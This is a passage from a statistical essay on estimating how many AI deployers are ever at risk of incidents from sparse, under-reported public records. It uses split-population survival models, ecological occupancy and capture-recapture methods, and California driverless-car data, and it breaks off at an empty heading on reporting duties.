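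With Weibull waiting times in that scenario, the corrected estimate of the characteristic's effect was still about 20% too small on average at every sample size. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 72% to 79% of the time. Increasing the sample from 50 people to 1,000 did not help because the added 950 all lacked the characteristic. Raising the number who had it from six to 25 in a sample of 1,000 cut the share of samples with monotone likelihood from 40% to 2.7%. Some of the poor coverage may come from using symmetric intervals instead of profile likelihood intervals.

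De Oliveira and Almeida also analysed 215 melanoma patients, 31 of whom developed metastases. All 31 had tumours with dividing cells. The correction changed the Weibull model's intercept from 22.7 (standard error 506) to 6.0 (standard error 0.8), and the effect of dividing cells became statistically significant.

### The penalty and the at-risk share

The Firth correction has a less welcome effect on the at-risk share, π. In the exponential split model for the invented record, with π on the usual logistic scale, the correction lowers the estimate of π from 0.245 to 0.20 and raises the estimated rate from 0.19 to 0.35 a year. The estimated number of censored deployers still at risk falls from about six to two.

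The nine incidents provide little support for this change. The unpenalised log-likelihood is 0.25 lower at the new values than at the old ones, so both fit the record about equally well. The change comes mostly from the penalty, since even a mild penalty can largely determine the estimate when the likelihood is nearly flat. On the logistic scale, π = 1 lies at infinity, where the information about π falls to zero, so the penalty rules out a population with no immune deployers whatever the data are.

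A reasonable compromise is to estimate the covariate coefficients with the correction and then re-estimate the two intercepts without it, as Alam and colleagues do for ordinary duration models. In a model without covariates, this returns the original estimate of 0.245 and its wide interval.

### Do split-population models suit sparse data?

Beger and colleagues suggest that split-population models may do better than ordinary ones when data are sparse. This is plausible if "sparse" means that most units never have the event, as in Schmidt and Witte's prison data, where the split model predicted better. But Schmidt and Witte had 1,540 people in their estimation sample, and the case for the split model is much weaker when data are sparse because there are few events in total.

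The invented record has nine incidents among 60 deployers, and the nine waiting times add up to 19 years. For such a record, the exponential split model estimates π below 1 only if that total is less than 21.9 years. If the fitted split model were exactly true, about a quarter of records with nine incidents would have a total above 21.9 years and give an estimate of π = 1, meaning no immune deployers. If every deployer were at risk, about a quarter of such records would still give an estimate of 0.245 or lower. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to whether any deployers are immune.

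The usual fitting algorithm also sometimes fails to converge in small samples, according to *A presmoothing approach for estimation in semiparametric mixture cure models* (2020). When this happens, smcure, a widely used R package, returns the values from the last allowed iteration without giving an error. According to the same paper, a wrong model for the timing of events can also bias the coefficients for who is at risk. An ordinary duration model makes assumptions about timing too, but they are not used to estimate who is immune.

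With about ten incidents, it makes sense to fit the ordinary model first, then use the split model to check how much the long-run forecast depends on assuming that everyone is at risk.

### How many parameters nine incidents can support

An old rule of thumb for regression is to have about ten events per estimated coefficient. Statisticians no longer treat ten as a sharp threshold, but a low ratio is a useful warning. The table gives the ratio for several models, counting intercepts and shape parameters as coefficients.

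| Model | Events | Parameters | Events per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented record, ordinary exponential | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Invented record, exponential split | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Invented record, Weibull split, one covariate in both regressions | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| De Oliveira and Almeida's melanoma patients | 31 | 12 | 2.6 |
| Xu and colleagues' simulations, lower event rate | about 100 | 13 | 7.7 |

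When the ratio is very low, adjusting for other factors can inflate an estimated effect. *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* (Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that estimated the effect of hydramnios, an excess of fluid around the baby, on newborn deaths. The unadjusted odds ratio was 21. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, in a model with 14 covariates and only 17 deaths, it rose to 60, with a 95% interval from 5.7 to 365. Gosho and colleagues consider an effect this large implausible and attribute the increase to sparse data.

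With so few incidents, only large effects can be detected, even when the model includes just one well-chosen characteristic of deployers. If half the deployers have the characteristic, the standard error of its effect on the log of the hazard is about 2/√(number of incidents), or 0.67 for nine incidents. The estimated effect would have to be nearly a fourfold increase in the hazard to be statistically significant. An 80% chance of detecting a characteristic that doubles the hazard would require about 65 incidents.

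The researcher should use at most one covariate for the invented record and choose it before looking at the incidents. That covariate should go in an ordinary duration model, not a split-population one, because nine incidents are too few to tell whether a characteristic makes deployers more likely to be at risk or only makes their incidents come sooner.

### Using outside knowledge

The alternative to dropping covariates is an informative prior, a statement about plausible parameter values made before seeing the data. The log-F family is convenient for covariates. Its log-F(2,2) version puts the odds ratio between 1/39 and 39 with 95% probability, a mild assumption for most characteristics of a deployer. In the example of public and other systems, this prior lowers the estimated odds ratio from 27 with Firth's method to 13, with an interval of about 2 to 240. The predicted number of incidents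 stays at nine because the prior applies only to the covariate, not the intercept.

Gosho and colleagues tested such priors in simulated logistic regressions with 5, 10 or 20 expected events and up to eight covariates. The odds ratios from maximum likelihood and from Firth's method were both considerably biased. Log-F priors reduced the bias when the covariate had a real effect, but the hyper-g prior worked better when it had none. Nobody knows in advance which case applies, so Gosho and colleagues recommend checking how much the results change with the method.

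Outside knowledge about timing helps most in estimating the at-risk share, π. Suppose inspections of similar systems had shown that half of at-risk deployers have their first reported incident within two years, which means a rate of 0.35 a year. With the rate fixed at 0.35, the estimate of π for the invented record is 0.18, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.31. Without fixing the rate, the interval runs from 0.09 to 1. If the inspections had suggested ten years instead of two, the estimate would be 0.51, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.87.

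Nine incidents provide little evidence for one rate over the other, so almost all of the difference between 0.18 and 0.51 comes from the prior. An informative prior on timing is therefore worth using only if it is based on evidence, such as inspections, audits or a longer record for a similar technology. A realistic prior would also cover a range of rates instead of fixing one, which would widen both intervals. Without such evidence, fitting fewer parameters and reporting the wide interval is better than narrowing it with a guess.

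## What under-reporting does to the never-at-risk share

Every estimate so far has assumed that all incidents become public. Without that assumption, the figure of 0.245 for the invented record estimates the share of deployers that will ever have a reported incident, which may be much smaller than π, the share that can have an incident. The gap depends on the reporting probability, r, and on whether a deployer with one unreported incident is likely to have its other incidents go unreported too.

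### One incident per deployer

The simplest case allows each at-risk deployer a single incident, perhaps because it withdraws the system afterwards. The incident becomes public at once, with probability r, or never. To have a reported incident by time t, a deployer must be at risk, must have had its incident, and must have failed to keep it quiet. The fraction of deployers without a reported incident is therefore

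1 − πr[1 − S(t)] = (1 − πr) + πrS(t)

This is the ordinary split-population curve with πr in place of π, and it levels off at 1 − πr. Since π and r appear only as a product, any two pairs with the same product fit any record equally well. Following more deployers for longer would improve the estimate of the product but would not separate π from r.

In the invented record, the estimated product of π and r is 0.245. Neither π nor r can exceed 1, so neither can be below 0.245. If r is between 0.3 and 1, π is between 0.245 (at r = 1) and 0.82 (at r = 0.3). The table shows what different values of r would mean for the 51 deployers with no reported incident.

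| Reporting probability r | At-risk share π | Already had an unreported incident | Incident still to come | Never at risk | First reports still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.245 | 0 | 6 | 45 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 9 | 11 | 31 | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 21 | 19 | 11 | 5.7 |
| 0.245 | 1 | 28 | 23 | 0 | 5.7 |

All four rows give the nine reported incidents exactly the same probability, but the number of deployers that can never have an incident ranges from 45 to zero.

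The table also leaves out sampling error. The 95% interval for the product runs from about 0.09 to 1, so even an exact value for r would not narrow π down much. If r were known to be 0.3, the interval for π would run from 0.31 to 1.

### Incidents that recur

Many systems stay in use after an incident and have more of them. Let λ now stand for the rate at which an at-risk deployer has incidents of any kind, reported or not, and let each incident have its own independent chance r of becoming public. In a short period of length h, the chance of a reported incident is rλh. The first report therefore arrives at rate rλ, and the fraction of deployers without one is

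(1 − π) + π exp(−rλt)

In this case, poor reporting slows the curve's fall but does not change its plateau, which is 1 − π for any r above zero. This makes π identifiable in principle. Only the product rλ can be estimated, however, so we still cannot tell from the record whether incidents are common and mostly hidden or rare and mostly public.

Ecologists arrived at the same formula while studying species that are present but hard to find. *Optimal surveillance strategy for invasive species management when surveys stop after detection* treats detections at an occupied site as random events with a constant rate, so the time to the first one is exponential. Ferreira, Filipe and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling stream fish distributions using interval‐censored detection times*, used this approach for six fish species in a Portuguese river system. They passed an electric current through stretches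 of stream and recorded the five-minute interval in which each species first appeared. For a stretch with no sighting, the likelihood is the chance that the species was absent plus the chance that it was present but unseen, just as it is (1 − π) + πS(t) for a censored deployer.

Ferreira and colleagues also simulated surveys of 150 sites and found the estimates unbiased. In their sparsest setting, a quarter of sites were occupied and the survey was long enough to find the species at 65% of those, which gives about 24 expected detections. The model fitted to the invented record has similar proportions, with 24.5% at risk and 61% of those reported within five years, but the record contains only nine reports. The simulated detection times also followed the exponential curve that the model assumed.

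Poor reporting in this case means that follow-up has to be 1/r times as long, or five times as long if r is 0.2. The fitted rate of 0.19 a year would then be rλ, so an at-risk deployer would have 0.95 incidents a year. If all of them became public, 95% of at-risk deployers would have a reported incident within about three years, and fewer than 1% would still have none at year five. With only one incident in five becoming public, reaching 95% takes the 16 years calculated earlier. The record could therefore fail the follow-up checks because reporting is poor rather than because incidents are rare.

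Even here, a clean public record is weak evidence that a deployer has caused no harm. About 5.7 of the 51 deployers without a report would be at risk, and about 98% of those would have had at least one unreported incident by year five.

### Deployers whose incidents never come out

The recurring case depends on every incident having a fresh chance of being publicized. But some deployers' incidents go unreported for lasting reasons. Their customers may sign confidentiality agreements, or the people they harm may not know that AI was involved, as when a job applicant rejected by software sees only a rejection letter.

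If a share s of at-risk deployers never have an incident reported, the curve becomes

[1 − π(1 − s)] + π(1 − s) exp(−rλt)

where r now applies only to the other at-risk deployers. The plateau is at 1 − π(1 − s), and the product problem is back, with 1 − s in the place of r. For the invented record, s could be anything from 0 to 0.755. A silent deployer and an immune one both produce an empty row every year, so no length of follow-up can tell them apart.

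Even partial under-reporting can make an at-risk deployer look as if it were never at risk. A deployer with 0.95 incidents a year, of which one in a hundred becomes public, would wait more than a century on average for its first public report. A longer record will eventually reveal most at-risk deployers if incidents stay hidden mostly by luck, such as a busy news week, but not if they stay hidden mostly because of the deployer's situation.

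### When reporting differs between deployers

Deployers probably differ widely in how likely their incidents are to make the news, and this biases the estimated at-risk share downwards even when every deployer's incidents have some chance of being reported. In a simple example, 40% of deployers are at risk, and each of these has one incident a year. Half of the at-risk deployers are well known and have 40% of their incidents made public, compared with 4% for the obscure half. An exponential split model fitted to five years of data on an unlimited number of such deployers would estimate the at-risk share at 0.26 instead of 0.40. The curve flattens early for the same reason as when incident rates vary between deployers.

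The same bias occurs in wildlife surveys. *On site occupancy models with heterogeneity (2022)* confirms earlier findings that models underestimate how many sites a species occupies when they ignore differences in detection between sites. More flexible models can help, but their estimates are less precise. *Bayesian Non-Parametric Detection Heterogeneity in Ecological Models (2020)* simulated a species that occupied 70% of sites and was harder to find at some than at others. Observers had six chances to find it at each site. A model that assumed no particular pattern of differences gave central estimates near 70%, but its upper limit became less certain as the difficult sites became more difficult. For AI incidents, the upper limit on the at-risk share matters to anyone worried about hidden harm.

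Worse errors arise when reporting depends on the same characteristics as risk. Suppose 30% of deployers in English-speaking countries and 60% of those elsewhere are at risk, and each at-risk deployer eventually has one incident. If the probability that an incident is reported is 0.6 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, then 18% of the first group and 12% of the second will eventually have a reported incident, so the safer group looks more dangerous. With enough data, a regression on the public record would estimate this reversed effect very precisely.

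Language and the type of harm are both likely sources of this error. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, databases built from news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse ones. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian and a benefits system that underpays thousands of people by a few pounds a week may both do serious harm, but the benefits system's deployer is much more likely to end up on the plateau.

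A deployer's fame could have an effect in either of the model's two regressions. If incidents recur and each has its own chance of publicity, fame brings the first report sooner and belongs in the timing regression. If obscure deployers can keep their incidents quiet permanently, fame will appear to raise the probability that a deployer is at risk. A large coefficient for fame in the at-risk regression may therefore have nothing to do with how safe the systems are.

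### Separating risk from reporting

In 1980 the economist Dale Poirier analysed a model of two yes-or-no outcomes in which researchers record a "yes" only when both outcomes are "yes". For deployers, the outcomes would be having an incident and having it reported. *Identification in multivariate partial observability probit* (Poirier, 2014) extended the model to more than two outcomes, which would allow being at risk to be included as a separate step.

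The model has a regression for each outcome. *Bivariate probit with partial observability*, a user guide for the statistical package Stata, warns that the model is particularly difficult to estimate when both regressions use the same covariates. The parameters may then not be identifiable.

The most useful covariate would affect reporting but not risk, as the strength of the local press might. Suppose 30% of deployers in places with strong local newspapers eventually have a reported incident, against 10% elsewhere, and that deployers in both places are equally likely to be at risk. Then reporting is three times as likely where newspapers are strong. Because r cannot exceed 1, it is at most a third elsewhere, and π is at least 0.30 in both places. This raises the lower bound on π, but π could still be as high as 1. Finding its exact value would require a group of deployers for which r is known,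 ideally one where almost every incident is reported.

It is also hard to be sure that such a covariate has no effect on risk. Cities with strong newspapers tend to have large companies, which may use AI for more consequential decisions.

*Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein 1990) developed a version of this approach for regulatory violations that inspectors may miss. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein 1991) applied it to audits of American tax returns for 1982 and 1985. One equation described how much tax each person evaded, and another described how much of it the examiner found. The choice of examiner could affect detection but not evasion, so Feinstein estimated a separate detection rate for each examiner with at least 15 audits in the sample, 43 examiners in each year.

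The average examiner found about half of the evasion, so total evasion was nearly twice what the audits had detected. This implied a tax gap of $83.7 billion for 1987. The tax authority's own estimate was $84.9 billion, based largely on a study in which examiners rechecked some returns with extra information. The close agreement between such different methods is encouraging.

When Feinstein modelled two kinds of evasion separately, examiners appeared slightly worse at catching overstated deductions than unreported income. The reverse should be true, because deductions leave a paper trail. Feinstein concluded that differences between detection rates are easier to estimate than their absolute level. The level depends on how good the best examiners are, and estimates of that ranged from about 75% to over 90% across the models. As a remedy, Feinstein suggested having outstanding examiners work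 through a set of reference cases. The equivalent for AI would be a very thorough inspection of a few dozen deployers, including many that have never been in the news.

### Relying on the shape of a curve

Without a known detection rate, the level of r has to be inferred from the mathematical form of the model. If the chance of an incident is a × exp(bx) and the chance of a report is c × exp(dz), the record determines b, d and the product ac, but not a or c separately. According to Feinstein, this exponential case is the only standard form for which the absolute levels are formally unidentifiable.

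Sólymos and Lele (2015), in *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods*, give a stricter condition for estimating a species' presence from a single visit to each site. At least one of the two probabilities, presence or detection, must follow a formula that does not keep the same form when multiplied by an arbitrary constant. Exponential curves fail this condition, as do straight lines and logistic curves that level off at an unknown value below 1. An ordinary logistic curve meets it, because the way it bends as it approaches 1 shows how high it is. The method also requires at least one continuous covariate. The covariates for presence and detection must not all be the same, or the data might separate the two curves without showing which is which.

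Knape and Korner-Nievergelt objected that detection might well follow a logistic curve with a ceiling below 1, in which case data from a single visit show only relative differences. Sólymos and Lele accept the mathematics but argue that such cases are rare in practice. For AI incidents, a ceiling below 1 seems the natural assumption, because even the most famous company settles some complaints in private, and becoming more famous would not make those complaints public.

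The bend in a logistic curve is also hard to see when probabilities are low. Doubling the odds raises a 3% chance to 5.8%, almost the 6% an exponential curve would give, but raises a 50% chance only to 67%. If few deployers have incidents and few incidents become public, nearly all the data come from the part of the curve where the two forms look alike. Sólymos and Lele acknowledge that estimating presence and detection from one yes-or-no observation per site is extremely difficult. *Integrated community occupancy models (2021)* allows for weak identification if detection varies with covariates and there are many sites and years, but nine incidents are far too few for this.

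### Repeated chances of detection

More visits are a sounder basis than a more convenient formula. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, showed how to estimate the share of sites a species occupies from several visits to each. Let ψ be the chance that a site is occupied and p the chance of detecting the species on one visit to an occupied site. A site where observers heard toads on the second and fourth of five visits contributes

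ψ(1 − p)p(1 − p)p(1 − p)

and a site where they never heard any contributes

ψ(1 − p)⁵ + (1 − ψ)

Sites with at least one detection are certainly occupied, so we can use how often observers miss toads at those sites to estimate p, the probability of detecting toads that are present. We can then use p to estimate how many of the sites with no detections are also occupied. Neither estimate requires a covariate or a special curve.

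MacKenzie and colleagues tried this on volunteers' records from 29 wetland sites in Maryland. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 sites, or 34%, and the model estimated that toads occupied 49%, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The correction for the spring peeper, which was heard more often, was only from 83% to 85%. In simulations with 20 to 60 sites, the estimates were reasonably unbiased when there were at least five visits and the chance of detection on each was at least 0.3. When detection was less likely, the estimated share sometimes went to 1, with a standard error that was far too small.

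For deployers, a visit could be a yearly audit, a survey of staff or a search of one more source of reports. The method assumes that a deployer's status does not change between visits, that no visit produces a false detection, and that the visits are independent. Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because two newspapers that print the same agency story have made only one detection, and a confidentiality agreement can prevent detection on every visit. Both problems make detection look more reliable than it is, so the method underestimates the at-risk share.

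Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2013), in *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models*, are much more critical. They fitted the model to records of two Australian birds and often found several solutions to the equations. Whatever the data, one solution is that every site is occupied. For the rarer bird, estimated occupancy swung between zero and one from survey to survey. Their main objection is that a species is easier to detect where it is more abundant, which can make the corrected estimates about as biased as those that ignore missed detections. The data don't show which estimates are better. The number of incidents at a deployer corresponds to abundance, since a firm with fifty incidents is more likely to have one reported than a firm with two.

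Prior assumptions can affect the estimate as much as the visits do. *Is non-informative Bayesian analysis appropriate for wildlife management (2015)* describes a survey with three visits per site in which observers found the species at 37% of sites. Two common ways of writing the same model gave estimates of 56% and 80% for the share of sites occupied, though both used priors meant to have no influence. Anyone who reports a corrected at-risk share from a small AI incident record should first try at least two sets of priors.

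### Recorded incidents that were not incidents

A record can also contain false entries. A journalist may blame an AI system for a decision a person made, or an editor may attribute a real incident to the wrong company. Miller (2011) notes in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* that ecologists have paid less attention to false detections than to missed ones.

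False reports gradually remove the plateau. If every deployer, immune or not, attracts false reports at a rate of 0.01 a year, 18% of the immune ones will have a "first incident" within 20 years, and eventually all of them will. In a short record, the effect of one false report depends on its date. If the incident at year 4.3 in the invented record was an error and deployer 9 had no incident in five years, correcting the record lowers the estimated at-risk share from 0.245 to 0.16. If the incident at year 0.4 was the error instead, correcting it raises the estimate to 0.39, because the remaining incidents no longer become much less frequent over time.

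Bagozzi, Joo and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Split Population Survival Model for Duration Data*, model this error by splitting the recorded events into true and false ones, whereas the usual model splits the censored units. If α is the probability of a false event, a recorded event contributes α + (1 − α)f(t) to the likelihood and a censored unit contributes (1 − α)S(t).

In simulations with 1,000 to 2,000 cases, 5% of them false events, the 95% intervals contained the true values at most 8% of the time with an ordinary model and about 95% of the time with the new one. Bagozzi and colleagues also re-analysed a study of how long civil wars last. The study counted a war as over once battle deaths had stayed below 25 a year for two years, although some wars continue at that level for longer. In the ordinary models, wars in richer countries seemed to end sooner, if anything, but after the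 correction they lasted longer.

The published formula needs care with a small record because it adds a probability to a density, and the size of a density depends on the unit of time. With an exponential curve, the likelihood for the invented record is highest when all nine incidents are false if time is measured in years, but when none are false if it is measured in decades. Priors or covariates might prevent this, but with nine incidents it is better to read the reports behind each one and refit the model without any that look doubtful. Bagozzi and colleagues leave the opposite error, real events that nobody recorded, to further research.

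### Forecasting reports and judging safety

A forecast of first reported incidents can avoid most of these difficulties. In both the one-incident and recurring cases, the invented record implies 5.7 more first reports in the long run, about one of them in the sixth year, whether r is 0.3 or 1. The forecast is still very uncertain, but not knowing r adds no uncertainty as long as reporting stays the same.

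If reporting changes, the product is no longer enough to forecast further first reports. Suppose a new law doubles r from 0.3 to 0.6 at year five. When each deployer can have only one incident, the expected number of further first reports doubles from 5.7 to 11.4, even if none of the 21 hidden incidents from earlier years is ever reported. When incidents recur, the expected total stays at 5.7 but the reports arrive sooner, with 1.8 expected in the sixth year instead of one. Both cases fit the old record equally well, so it provides no basis for choosing between the forecasts.

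A claim about which deployers are safe depends on r even when reporting is stable. If every incident becomes public, a deployer that has gone five years without a reported incident has an 89% chance of never having been at risk. In the one-incident case, that chance is 60% if half of incidents become public and 22% if three in ten do. An insurer could reasonably set its prices from the public record if it covers only the cost of bad publicity, but not if it pays for the harm itself, because many of its claims might then come from deployers that have never been in the news. Since incidents can go unreported, 0.755 is better described as the never-reported share of the invented record than as the never-at-risk share.

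## Measuring how many incidents go unreported

An incident enters a database after somebody makes it public and somebody then adds it. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database. Comparing databases can show how many published incidents each one lacks. Measuring how many incidents are never made public is harder, because it requires a record of incidents that does not depend on the press. Such a record exists for driverless cars in California, but for few other uses of AI.

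### The California comparison

California's *Reporting Collisions* regulation required companies testing driverless cars to report, within ten days, any collision on a public road that damaged property or hurt somebody. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database, month by month from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had 0 to 4 incidents a month and the official record had 0 to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two counts was only 0.12. Late news coverage does not explain the low correlation, because shifting the database by two months raised it only to 0.20, which was the highest for any shift of up to six months and still not statistically significant.

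Abraham and colleagues also used each series to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on how high the count was and whether it was rising. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, which gives a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of only 0.06. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months. A search for abrupt shifts found three in the database and five in the official record, with only two in common.

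Two details in the paper are wrong. Abraham and colleagues base their percentages on 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months. They also write that California had at least one reported collision every month, which contradicts their own monthly range of 0 to 22. The zero is correct, since California's Department of Motor Vehicles lists no collisions for April 2020, November 2020 or December 2023. Fixing this would hardly change the result, because kappa would rise only to about 0.09 even if the database was also empty in those three months.

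The weak correlation is easy to over-interpret, because the database has so few incidents. From December 2020 to November 2024 it had 39, and the DMV's list has about 500 collisions for the same months, so the database had about 8% as many. Suppose it were a purely random sample of the collisions, with each having the same chance r of inclusion. The expected correlation between the monthly counts would be

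√[rv / (rv + (1 − r)m)]

where m is the average number of collisions a month and v is the variance. On the DMV's list, m is about 9 and v about 23, so the expected correlation is only 0.42. The observed 0.12 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.35. Luck therefore explains much of the mismatch, but probably not all of it.

The 8% is not a reporting probability, because the two series count different things. The official reports include every collision, however minor. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), 58% of the crashes reported between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. The database includes near misses, software faults and events in other states. For example, Abraham and colleagues counted a navigation app's behaviour during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla misrepresented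 its driver-assistance software.

The DMV's official list also seems to lack the best-known collision, in which a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian 20 feet on 2 October 2023. The list has Cruise collisions on 6 and 27 October but none on 2 October. This may be because companies then had to report collisions only for vehicles on testing permits.

The two records then moved in opposite directions. Cruise suspended its operations that month, and its officially reported collisions fell to nearly zero from six to eight a month. In the database, the average level of driverless-car incidents was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute this increase to heavier press coverage.

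They conclude that people who know an industry can learn more from the database than a formula would show. By reading individual reports, they identified Waymo's arrival in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its exit in 2023. But this was a weak test because they already knew the history.

Estimating r itself would require looking in the database for each official collision above some level of severity. For a split-population model, matching companies rather than collisions would be better. About two dozen companies appear on the DMV's list, and according to the Assembly, as many as 58 have simultaneously held permits to test with a driver. The permit records would identify the companies without a collision. The share of the two dozen that also appear in the AI Incident Database would estimate the chance that a company with a collision becomes publicly known for an incident.

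### Reports that arrive late

Some incidents missing from a database today will have been added by next year. For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between an incident and its first report. This average is misleading because a few very late reports dominate it. The log-normal curve the researchers fitted to the delays has a median of about 17 days.

To correct for delay, a researcher divides each recent count by the share of reports that should have arrived by now. On the fitted curve, 59% of incidents are public within 30 days. If a database has four incidents from about a month ago, the corrected count is 4/0.59, or 6.8. Abraham and colleagues correct only the latest six months, since 95% of the delays they observed were shorter than that. On their fitted curve, however, only 82% of reports arrive within six months.

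Deepfakes become public much faster. For incidents after 2021, Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day and a mean of 17 days, with 97.7% reported within four months. Some of the true delays may be longer, because the delay is recorded as zero whenever editors had to use the date of the first report as the date of the incident.

Delays measured from an existing database are also too short. A 2025 incident that takes three years to become public cannot be in a database downloaded in 2026, so the recent incidents in the download are mostly those that were reported quickly. It is safer to estimate the delay from older incidents, or to use a method that accounts for the missing long delays.

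In a duration model, the correction goes into the likelihood. Let G(x) be the probability that a report arrives within x years of the incident, among incidents that are eventually reported. The chance that an at-risk deployer has a recorded first incident by time t is then

∫₀ᵗ f(u) G(t − u) du

instead of 1 − S(t). With the exponential fit to the invented record and the delays of driverless cars, about 8% of the first incidents from the five years would still be missing at the end of year five. For a record of nine, that is less than one incident on average. But the missing incident would probably be a late one, and late incidents have a large effect on the estimated at-risk share.

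The correction recovers only incidents that will be reported eventually. G reaches 1 by definition, so an incident that stays secret has no effect on it.

### Two overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking what fraction of a second catch is marked. The same method works for two incident databases. Suppose the nine deployers in the invented record came from one database, and a second database has six deployers, four of which are also in the first. The first database then has two-thirds of the deployers in the second. If it also has two-thirds of all deployers with an incident, the total number of such deployers is 9/(2/3), or 13.5.

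Chapman's formula is a version of this with less bias in small samples. With n₁ and n₂ deployers on the two lists and m on both,

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

In the example, this gives 10 × 7/5 − 1 = 13. The two lists together name 11 different deployers, so about two are missing from both. The standard error is 2.2, so the total could easily be 11 or 17.

With lists this short, a single matching error noticeably changes the estimate. Missing that a subsidiary on one list belongs to a company on the other lowers m to three and raises the estimate to 16.5. Wrongly merging two firms with similar names raises m to five and lowers the estimate to 10.7.

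The formula also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a deployer's chance of being on the other. AI incident databases violate this assumption because they draw on the same news. Suppose 30 deployers had incidents and 13 of these reached the press. If one database picked nine of those 13 deployers at random and another picked six, they would share about four. Chapman's formula would then give 13, the number in the news. The other 17 deployers don't affect the estimate because neither database could have included them.

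The estimate is therefore too low, and merging more databases of the same kind would not help much. An incident at a famous company is likely to be on every list, which lowers the estimate further. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the share of incidents missing from company filings may differ for organisations that get less press coverage, and the same is probably true of databases.

Dependence between databases can also make the estimate too high. If one database covered only English-language news and the other only Chinese, they would share few incidents, and the formula would give a total that is far too high. When the databases draw on the same newspapers, though, it is reasonable to treat the result as a minimum.

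With three or more lists, a model can allow some of them to depend on each other. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses data on which of several reporting systems recorded each incident to estimate how many incidents and deaths they all missed. The result still depends on an assumption about the unrecorded incidents. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) applied several such models to cases of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among soldiers deployed in the 1991 Gulf War. The estimated number of cases ranged from 40 to 53, depending on the model.

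That study also shows how uneven reporting can distort a comparison between groups. Before correction, the yearly rate was 0.57 per 100,000 among deployed soldiers and 0.38 among the others, a ratio of 1.5. After correction, the rates were 0.76 and 0.44, a ratio of 1.7, because a larger share of the deployed soldiers' cases had been missing.

A useful second list of AI incidents would come from people who do not learn of them from the news, such as insurers, courts or a company's own customers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the US aviation regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Companies' own monitoring would not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud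 services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### Working from the amount of use

Another way to estimate r is to divide the number of incidents on record by the number expected to have happened. For example, if hospitals used an AI tool on two million scans a year and an audit found one injury for every 100,000 scans, we would expect 20 injuries a year. If two of those were in the databases, r would be about 0.1.

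Estimating how many incidents go unreported requires a measure of exposure, the amount of use that could lead to harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* sets out a procedure for comparing harm and exposure between two periods. The best evidence is a direct count from an authoritative source. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources. If those are missing too, the analyst asks experts for a range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

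The procedure compares periods because a steady reporting bias cancels out. If one incident in ten becomes public in both years and reports double, incidents have doubled too.

The framework's main example is the chatbot case study mentioned earlier, about conversations in which people in the United States bring up suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It starts from the estimated number of weekly users, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the case study applies this share to every chatbot. This gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

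The framework next estimates the share of conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Based on OpenAI's published tests, it puts this share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. The number of harmful conversations therefore rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, even though the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%.

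The estimated fall in harm per conversation comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests. Harm is estimated by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure returns that share, and the total number of users affects the result only by weighting the months. The example therefore shows that harm per conversation fell if OpenAI's figures are right and hold for other companies' chatbots. With rough guesses about the errors, the framework gives a weight of 59% to harm per conversation having fallen, 10% to its having risen, and 32% to no clear classification.

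The example cannot show how many people were harmed, or what r is. For 2025, the AI Incident Database had six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts that fitted the question, which is fewer than two for every million harmful conversations. But most of those conversations probably led to nothing that a journalist could have reported. Estimating r would require the number of injuries and deaths in which a chatbot played a part, which nobody has.

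Exposure is hard to measure even for driverless cars. Abraham and colleagues divided the database's 39 incidents by 23.4 million miles and got 1.67 incidents per million miles, with a slight downward trend that was not statistically significant. Their mileage came from reports that companies had to file only for cars on testing permits. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, much of it carrying passengers. The reports missed much of this driving, so the calculated rate is too high for the later years and the true decline was probably steeper.

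Comparisons between autonomous vehicles and human drivers also need a correction, because test drivers have to report every crash while ordinary drivers leave many minor ones unreported. *Autonomous Vehicle Accident Data Analysis* (2021) therefore uses human crash rates adjusted for under-reporting.

### Duties to report, as of December 2026

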